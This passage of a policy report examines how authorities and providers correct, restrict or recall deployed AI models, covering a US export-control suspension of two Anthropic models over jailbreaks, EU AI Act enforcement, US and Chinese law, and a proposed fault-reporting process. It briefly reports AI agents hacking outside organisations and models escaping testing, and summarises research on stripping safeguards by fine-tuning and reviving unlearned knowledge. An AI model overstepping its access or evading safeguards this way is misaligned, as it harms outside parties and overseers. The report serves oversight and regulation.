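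Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and no independent reviewer ruled on the dispute. Along with the fix, the company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It presented these promises partly as an extension of existing work, so it is unclear how many resulted from the suspension. Even a provider with a good case might agree to a lot to get its main product back.

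Other providers learned from the outcome that the government can shut down a model within days of its launch, but not which jailbreaks would lead it to do so. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

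#### What the speed shows

The government could have acted just as fast and still allowed a review. If it had issued the same order at the same time, with written reasons and a hearing five days later before someone not involved in the decision, Anthropic would still have disabled the models that night. If the reviewer had then accepted Anthropic's evidence, customers could have had Fable 5 back on 17 June, two weeks earlier than they did. A ruling for the government would have continued the suspension on a much stronger basis.

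An order can also affect far more people than it names. In this case, the Commerce Department restricted access for foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too because the provider had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. An authority that wants a narrow restriction has to find out whether the provider can carry it out.

### Where the time went

The table shows three of the cases by stage. Some stages share a figure because the companies and the government did not publish separate dates for them.

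| Stage | GPT-4o update | Grok's images | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About 2 days | 4 to 5 days from the edit button | Up to 3 days, including report and decision |
| Report | Within the 2 days | Same day | Included above |
| Decision | Less than a day for the interim measure, about a day for the rollback | 11 days for @Grok and 17 for the other routes, including the remedy | Included above |
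| Remedy | About 24 hours, including uptake | Included above | About 7 hours at most, including uptake |
| Uptake | Included above | Immediate, but the filters missed some images | Included above |

Switching off a hosted model or feature takes hours, and replacing it with an earlier version takes about a day. Repairing it can take much longer. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to train its classifier and satisfy the government, and Google took six months to bring back images of people. Both companies kept the disputed feature off during the repair, so the delay affected people who wanted to use the product rather than those it might harm.

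Grok is the exception. Nobody outside X and xAI knows how much of the 11 days before the first restriction the companies spent building filters and how much they spent deciding what to do. The split made no difference to the people in the photographs, because the companies could have switched off image generation on the first day and chose to leave it on.

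## What current law lets authorities order, and by when

When a provider leaves a harmful function running, as xAI did with Grok's image tool, an authority can stop it only if a law gives it that power. People often confuse three kinds of power:

- A reporting power lets an authority demand information, such as an account of an incident. The model stays in use.
- A repair power lets it demand a fix by a certain date.
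- A market power lets it restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall.

A law can set strict reporting rules without giving authorities the power to order a product off the market. A company that reports a fatal incident on time has met its reporting duty under California's AI safety law, which doesn't let the state take the model offline.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or works as a safety part in a lift. Three of its articles deal with correction.

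| | Article 20 | Article 73 | Article 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Report a serious incident | Correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| Trigger | The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act | The provider or deployer learns of the incident | A national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act |
| Deadline for the company | "Immediately" | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days |
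| Who decides | The provider | The provider | The authority |
| If the company misses it | Possible fine | Possible fine | The authority restricts or removes the system itself |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, simplified parts of the Act and postponed some of it, including Article 20. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

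Articles 73 and 79 have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so probably few providers have to report anything yet.

The reporting deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, which leaves room for argument about when that was, as there was over General Motors' ignition switches. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Under draft guidance from the Commission, if a deployer reports a problem and the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

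To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The provider doesn't have to wait for their permission, so this shouldn't delay an urgent patch for longer than it takes to send a message.

Article 79 gives national authorities their main power over AI systems on the market, and it covers any system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority first evaluates the system, with no time limit. If it finds a breach, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, and can then allow up to 15 more working days to fix the problem. Together, these two periods take about five weeks.

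If the company still hasn't fixed the system, the authority restricts or removes it in its own country and tells the rest of the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the restriction counts as justified unless another country or an EU official objects within three months, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the original notice to rule, or 60 days for a banned practice. The restriction can stay in place meanwhile.

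### General-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on them, through its AI Office. It has a separate article for each step:

1. Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
2. Article 92 lets it test the model and demand access, including to source code.
3. Article 93 lets it request a fix, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall.
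4. Article 94 gives the provider the right to a hearing.

Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most of them have signed, turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days.

Officials may hold a structured dialogue before requesting information, access or a recall, so one case can include three rounds of open-ended talks. Officials can skip them, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its existing compliance talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue.

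Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a recall, and a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The fine is one-off, so it doesn't grow with each day the model stays online.

The Omnibus created a stronger penalty for finished products. When one company makes both the model and the AI system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office also supervises the system. The Office can order the company to comply within a "reasonable period" and then charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. A company that earned more than that per day from the disputed function could still profit from refusing.

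### Interim measures under Regulation 2026/1755

The European Commission had no detailed procedure for cases against general-purpose models until *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* came into force on 10 August 2026.

Its most important provision for dangerous models is Article 5(3), which lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider appears to have broken the Act. The *prima facie* standard is probably easier to meet than the one Ofcom complained about, which requires the regulator to show that a breach is likely.

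The provider's right to a hearing comes from the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, reproduced by EUR-Lex (2024). An EU authority must state the "exact grounds" for its decision, which the US government did not do in writing when it suspended Fable 5. If the authority acts urgently without a hearing, it must hear the company "as soon as possible" afterwards and review the decision "promptly".

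Neither phrase sets a number of days, and Article 5(3) gives the order no expiry date. The Commission also reviews its own order. A provider with a good defence could wait a long time for an answer. The US Supreme Court found the same fault in John Barchi's suspension.

The power could also leave users unprotected, because it requires an apparent infringement and so doesn't cover a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule. By contrast, national authorities can demand action on a high-risk system even when it complies with the Act.

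A provider would probably also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The regulation rests on two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for testing models and imposing fines, and neither clearly covers keeping a model off the market. The Commission could answer that an interim order is just an urgent form of the restriction that Article 93 of the Act already allows. A provider could also argue that the power ends once formal proceedings open, because Article 5(3) of the regulation mentions interim measures only "before opening proceedings", though such a limit would make little sense.

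The EU's Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Under the EU treaties, a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a provider can't keep a model on sale just by suing. The court can, however, suspend the decision on request.

### Where a provider could still gain time

In an ordinary case, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, considers the reply and then decides whether to impose a fine. The model stays available throughout unless the Commission uses one of its other powers. The regulation prevents several common kinds of delay but still allows others.

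| Step | What the rules say | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before a request | Optional, with no time limit | Large, if the Commission agrees to talk |
| Reply to the findings | At least 21 days and at most 50 pages, and the Commission can ignore late replies | Small |
| Extensions | The provider must ask before the deadline and give reasons | Moderate, because there is no limit on their number or length |
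| Access to the file | Begins only after the preliminary findings | Moderate |
| Confidentiality claims | The Commission can reject claims that nobody justifies in time | Small |
| Promises to fix the problem | Can end the case, but the Commission can reopen it | Large, if nobody checks the fix |

The March draft gave providers at least 14 days to reply, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission raised the minimum to three weeks in the final text, which is still short for a complicated technical case. The 50-page limit stops a company from overwhelming officials with argument. Annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit, but they must be proportionate in number and length, so the Commission has grounds to object to thousands of unsorted pages.

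Access to the file often causes long disputes because the file contains other companies' secrets. To address this, the regulation gives access to the whole file to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can't pass it on to the provider. They have one week to ask for a version that the provider can see. The Commission can still hold back a document in exceptional circumstances.

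If a company claims a document is confidential and the Commission disagrees, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection and publish a disclosure date at least a week later. This procedure is much firmer than the US rule for disputed documents about consumer products.

Two smaller opportunities for delay remain. Providers can question the independence of the experts who test their model. The Commission must also give the sender of an electronic filing a reasonable time to correct it if it is unreadable or has an invalid signature. An official can limit both kinds of delay by refusing to pause the rest of the case.

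The larger delays depend on whether the Commission chooses to hold talks, how many extensions it grants and when it issues its findings. After the provider replies, the Commission has no legal deadline for its decision.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far it seems to have used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Mätzler is the better source for the date because he represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

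In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

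Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could therefore argue that a test which reached other companies' computers took place in real-world conditions. If it loses that argument, it may have no infringement on which to base an interim order.

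By 6 December, more than seven weeks after Virkkunen's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not publicly asked either company to restrict or recall a model, though its spokesman had mentioned the possibility in September.

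### The United States

The United States has no federal law designed for recalling AI models. It has state reporting laws, export controls and a federal law on sexual images.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Take It Down Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Report a critical safety incident | Report a critical safety incident | Remove an intimate image published without consent | Stop supplying foreign nationals |
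| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 48 hours | Set by the order |
| Clock start | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | The platform receives a valid request | The order |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The platform | The Commerce Department |
| If the company misses it | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Action by the Federal Trade Commission | Civil or criminal penalties |
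| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | May 2026 for the removal duty | Already in force |

The two state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models. The incidents they cover include catastrophic harm and a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, but many ordinary faults would not count. New York's legislature passed a version that also barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

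Of the four, the Take It Down Act has the best rule for when the deadline starts. The 48 hours begin when the person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends a request, so the platform can't postpone the deadline by investigating whether it has a problem. The Act also covers deepfakes. But it deals with one image at a time, so X could delete every reported picture within two days while Grok went on making new ones. It also applies mainly to services that publish users' content, so a standalone chatbot may fall outside it.

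#### Export control as a recall power

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known time the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because supplying controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on agency procedure and judicial review. A company can still challenge an order on constitutional grounds, but it can't rely on the usual right to have a court review whether the department adequately explained its decision. The department has no deadline for hearing the company or reviewing the order.

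Export controls are also poorly suited to most AI faults. They require a foreign policy or national security reason, so they would be hard to use against a chatbot that gives American patients the wrong drug doses. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a provider that could would be able to keep a faulty model running for Americans. Export rules generally exclude freely available information, which limits their use against a published open-weight model.

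Deployers also bear this burden. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's internal tools may send requests to a suspended model without staff realising, for example when software automatically switches to the newest version. The firm advised companies to find every such connection and record when they cut it off.

#### Federal proposals

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Daily penalties make delay more expensive, though $250,000 is a small sum for the largest providers.

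In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government evaluators inside AI laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

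Sacks has a point about the motive, since Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business. But the waiting period would mainly affect the few companies able to build such models, including Anthropic. The plan has a bigger weakness for correction, which is that it mostly controls how companies develop models. If a hospital discovered a fault in a chatbot it already uses, it would still need an authority with the power to act and a deadline for acting.

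### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since August 2023, give authorities a direct power to suspend a generative AI service. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities.

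Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider or order it to correct a violation by a set date. If the provider refuses, or if the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The threat of suspension gives the provider a good reason to meet the deadline.

The same measures show why such a power needs limits. Illegal content in China includes material the government considers a threat to state power, so officials can suspend a chatbot for political speech as well as for dangerous advice. The measures also set no deadline for the regulator to open a case, decide it or review a suspension.

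### Deadlines for authorities

Most of these laws require companies to report within hours or days, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does the same for software flaws that attackers are exploiting. Few of them set a deadline for the authority to decide how to respond.

The main exception is Article 73 of the AI Act, which gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider reports a serious incident. If the system presents a serious risk that nothing else would remove, those measures must include a withdrawal, a recall or a ban on supply. The AI Office has the same deadline for high-risk systems it supervises.

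The other deadlines apply at the start and end of a case. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office has four months to say whether it will use its powers, but no deadline for finishing the case. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to fine a provider of a general-purpose model. Each request for information or invitation to talks restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court.

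Even under the seven-day rule, nothing happens automatically if the authority misses the deadline. Suppose a high-risk medical system contributes to a patient's death and the provider reports it on day 10. The authority should act by day 17, but if it does nothing, the hospital can still use the system on day 18.

EU law already makes some outcomes automatic when authorities don't respond. When customs officers hold a suspicious shipment at the border, they can release it unless the market authority asks within four working days to keep it on hold, provided the other formalities are complete. Under Article 79, a restriction that one country has already imposed is confirmed if other governments stay silent. Neither rule restricts a dangerous AI system when the first authority fails to decide.

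## Choosing between a patch, a restriction, a rollback and a shutdown

An order to "restrict" a model can mean different things. In the Grok case, X and xAI could have disabled the edit button, all image generation or the whole chatbot, and each choice would have affected a different number of users.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues described limits on who can use a model, how often, which of its abilities work and what people may use it for, with shutdown as the last resort. They expected providers to combine these measures. They also separated containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. A provider often needs both, because containment can take minutes while remediation can take weeks.

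### The measures compared

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most disruptive. The times are estimates based partly on the GPT-4o, Gemini and Fable 5 cases. They assume that the provider built the necessary controls in advance.

| Measure | Time to apply | What it fixes | What it breaks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions or an added filter | Hours for instructions, days or weeks for a newly trained filter | A narrow fault that the provider can describe | Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones | Repeat the reported requests in many wordings, and count the harmless requests it blocks |
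| Feature switched off | Hours | Faults confined to that feature | All legitimate use of the feature | Try to reach the feature through every app and partner product |
| Limits on users or volume | Minutes to hours | Misuse by known accounts, or harm that depends on volume | Work by heavy users | Look for the same activity from new accounts |
| Requests routed to an older model | Hours, if a filter already picks them out | Dangers that only the newer model poses | The quality of some answers | Give the older model the same requests |
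| Rollback | About a day | Faults that the latest version introduced | Later improvements, and products adapted to them | Test the older version for the new fault and for its own old ones |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Faults in the model's own behaviour | Sometimes unrelated behaviour | Repeat all earlier tests, and try to bring the fault back |
| Full shutdown | Hours | All further harm from a hosted model | Everything that depends on it | Confirm that partners' copies are off too |

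How these options rank by disruption can change from case to case. For example, a filter that blocks a tenth of all requests disrupts more people than a rollback that hardly anyone notices.

Limits on users work best when a few people cause the harm. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company lowers the hourly request limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers could break into the approved accounts, so the company can't exempt anyone and shuts the model down. O'Brien and colleagues also suggested removing earlier versions of a model when it is unclear whether a rollback would solve the problem.

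Routing a request to an older model still gives the user an answer, but the user should know which model wrote it. A doctor checking a diagnosis, for example, needs to know if the answer came from a weaker model. Anthropic at first made one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. It then apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users whenever it rerouted a request.

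### Why a model is harder to patch than code

A programmer can often find the faulty line in a program, change it and rerun the input that failed, but an AI model rarely has a single faulty line. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe these models as inherently statistical and cite research in which adding redundant words to a prompt made the answers significantly worse. A fix that works for the reported wording may therefore fail when another user words the request differently.

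Testing can't easily rule out a rare fault. If the fault still occurs in a share *r* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So 300 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests, all resembling real use. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring a model after repairing it.

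Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Improving the filter to 99.5% reduces the chance to 39%. Keeping the 99% filter but suspending the account after five blocked attempts reduces the chance to about 5%, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

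A patch can also change other behaviour unintentionally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends turning every incident into a regression test, which developers repeat after later changes to check that the fault hasn't returned.

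#### Filters and legitimate work

A stricter filter usually blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A loose filter stops 80 of the harmful requests and blocks 500 legitimate ones, while a strict filter stops 95 and blocks 20,000. The strict filter therefore blocks 1,300 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but not if they concern rude jokes.

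Anthropic accepted a trade like this when it launched Fable 5. It had judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it used a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and rerouted them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new version of the filter reduced this rerouting by about 85%. The company spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. The new filter still reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug researchers can't rely on the model.

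The improvement shows that a provider can reduce the drawbacks of a crude filter with more work. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't include the share that either version missed.

Filters can obstruct people dealing with an emergency. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading American model during a cyberattack, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team instead analysed more than 17,000 logs on its own servers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models. His company's business is hosting such models, but the problem he described was real. A provider could reduce it by giving a less restrictive version to security teams it has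 already checked.

### Does retraining remove a behaviour?

A filter leaves the underlying model unchanged. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright, argues that a model can still contain copied works after a filter stops it from displaying them, and that people may be able to extract those works. If the stored copy itself is unlawful, adding a filter may not be enough.

In machine unlearning, developers adjust a model's parameters to try to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, without training a new model from scratch. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites studies suggesting that many of these methods mainly make the model less likely to express the knowledge. Researchers have brought it back with a small amount of further training, sometimes on unrelated, harmless data, or by giving the model examples during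 a conversation. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concludes that current methods have fundamental limitations.

Ordinary retraining has a similar weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. The abilities remain, and a little more training can revive them.

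This is less serious for a hosted model, because users normally can't alter its parameters and the provider can add filters and suspend accounts. Even so, a provider that says it has removed a dangerous ability should test that claim by trying to restore the ability, both through further training and in long conversations. Asking the model directly would miss an ability that is only hidden.

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a more durable method, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the scientific evidence, cites findings that this prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. But this method requires training a new model, so it can't serve as an urgent repair.

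### Protecting people who depend on the model

If a provider shuts down a hosted model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' records, staff may have to treat that day's patients without summaries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that AI increasingly works as critical infrastructure, so one failure can spread across organisations. The agenda describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

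O'Brien and colleagues recommended that providers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. The hospital should check that its fallback doesn't share the fault, a particular risk with an earlier model from the same provider. The hospital also needs enough trained people to do the work by hand. For some very dangerous decisions, O'Brien and colleagues thought it might be safer to limit the use of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

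A provider whose contracts promise that its model will be available 99.9% of the time may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that contracts include an exception for emergencies, allow the provider to restrict the model, and settle in advance what refunds customers will get. They also advised providers to keep records of who uses a model for what, so that they can contact safety-critical customers before other businesses and individual subscribers.

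A staged shutdown gives these customers time to switch. Suppose criminals are using the hospital's model for cyberattacks, and the summaries themselves are sound. The provider could proceed as follows:

1. In the first hour, it cuts off the general public and calls the hospitals.
2. For the next 72 hours, approved hospitals can use the model only to summarise records.
3. After that, it switches the model off completely.

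An exemption for essential users makes sense only when the fault doesn't endanger the people they serve. If the summaries were leaving out patients' allergies, for example, the hospitals should be the first to lose access.

Rehearsals show whether such a plan works. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. These can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but a hospital should also run on its fallback for a few hours to find out whether it can cope.

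A rehearsal should also establish who can act at night. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's senior executives are asleep when a model starts hijacking other users' requests. A sharp rise in bad answers triggers an automatic cutoff for most users, and the security team's leader then shuts the model down without waiting for approval. Real plans can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one provider promised to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" without specifying precisely what would trigger the removal.

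### Open-weight models

Most of these measures can't reach existing copies of an open-weight model, and users can ignore a corrected version. The remaining options are all weaker than a recall:

- **Removal from hosting sites** makes new copies harder to find.
- **A stricter licence** may deter companies from using later versions, but it usually doesn't change the terms for copies people already have, and criminals will ignore it.
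- **Warnings** can reach careful users, though the provider often doesn't know who they are.
- **Action against deployers** can stop a particular business from using the model.

The last option works best against companies that can be found and have something to lose. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised product liability rules, so it may have to pay for harm from defects. They also recommend keeping the original version so that investigators can test whether the provider or the later changes caused the fault.

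The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people probably use them through companies that run them as a service. An authority could order those companies to stop, which would cut off users who never downloaded a copy. The order would not affect an organisation that runs the model on its own servers, such as Hugging Face. Having its own servers also protected Hugging Face during the cyberattack, because no provider could cut off its access to GLM 5.2.

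#### Civitai's removal of deepfake models

Civitai is a website where people share image models, many of them small add-on files that teach an existing model to draw a particular person or style. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had found nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, an average of about 430 per model.

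Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after giving the uploaders a short notice period, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Other users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and some shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. They had uninformative names such as "Test model", but a separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new location. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's report.

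On these figures, roughly a tenth of the deleted models were publicly available again. Nobody knows how many more survive on private computers. Advance notice protects the customers of a hosted model, but when a model can be downloaded, notice also gives people time to copy it. A hosting site that decides to remove a dangerous model should therefore block downloads before announcing the decision.

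*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that major hosting sites prohibit or restrict, including sexual images and copyright infringement. About 12% were still accessible after their original site banned them. That is a share of all the models studied, not just the banned ones, so it doesn't measure how often bans succeed.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 surviving copies archived on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could find and remove many of them by searching for each file's digital fingerprint, a code calculated from its contents. The search would miss altered copies, because even a small change produces a different fingerprint.

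Removal can still reduce harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although determined people can find copies elsewhere. For example, someone who wants a deepfake of a classmate may give up if the first search finds nothing.

#### Stricter checks before release

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model needs a wider margin of safety before release than a hosted one, because later corrections are so weak. Z.AI, which makes GLM 5.2, helped write their framework, so it carries some weight as a concession from the industry. The framework also emphasises the benefits of open models, including independent research and use in places without a reliable internet connection.

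*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass safety tests that modified versions of it would fail, and cites research in which people removed safeguards with a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. Before publishing a model, a provider should therefore spend at least that much trying to remove its safeguards, and base the decision to publish on what the model can do without them.

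## Setting severity levels, deadlines and automatic escalation

A pharmacist who finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot needs to know whom to tell and how soon someone will act. None of the main AI laws fully specifies this, so we propose a process below. It combines rules that have worked for software flaws and product recalls with others that would have prevented some of the worst delays. Most countries would need new legislation to make it binding, though providers could adopt parts of it voluntarily.

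The process needs three bodies besides the provider:

- An intake desk receives reports, tests them and grades their severity. It is independent of providers and has staff on duty at all hours.
- The authority, such as the EU's AI Office, orders restrictions and makes the final decision.
- A review panel hears the provider's objections and takes over any decision that the authority fails to make on time.

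### Receiving a report

Anyone should be able to report a fault, including users, deployers, researchers and the provider's own staff. Competitors should be able to report too, if they declare their interest.

Many people have nowhere to send a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance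 on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A provider may also have a legal reason to ignore a report, because a record of a known danger could help people sue it. Reports should therefore go to the intake desk, which immediately forwards them to the provider, the authority and any other provider whose model has the same fault. A confidentiality agreement should not block this, but it could stop the finder from publishing a working method before the fault is fixed. The desk could build on FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at several US universities released in July 2026. The tool sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which already coordinates reports of software flaws.

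A report would need only:

- the name of the product
- the requests and answers that show the fault, or a record of an injury
- the harm that the fault has caused or could cause
- the severity level that the reporter thinks is right
- contact details, which the desk can withhold from the provider

The reporter doesn't have to explain the cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which assume a finished analysis lead to "premature and unreliable reports". A short first report with later updates avoids this problem.

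Deadlines run from the moment the report reaches the intake desk. The European Commission's rule in Regulation 2026/1755 is weaker. Documents sent to it electronically count as received on the day it acknowledges them, and time periods begin on the next working day. If the intake desk used these rules, the deadline for a report sent on Friday evening and acknowledged on Monday would not start running until Tuesday.

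The desk decides whether a report is complete, and a report counts as complete if the desk doesn't reply in time. Worthless AI-written reports could still overwhelm the desk, as they did the developers of curl. The desk should therefore merge reports of the same fault and count deadlines from the first one. A reporter who repeatedly exaggerates should lose the right to propose a severity level.

### Grading the severity

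Software companies commonly grade flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its basic score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage the attack would do. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks that Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes as explicitly modelled on CVSS. It has four criteria:

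- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks that the same technique makes possible.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

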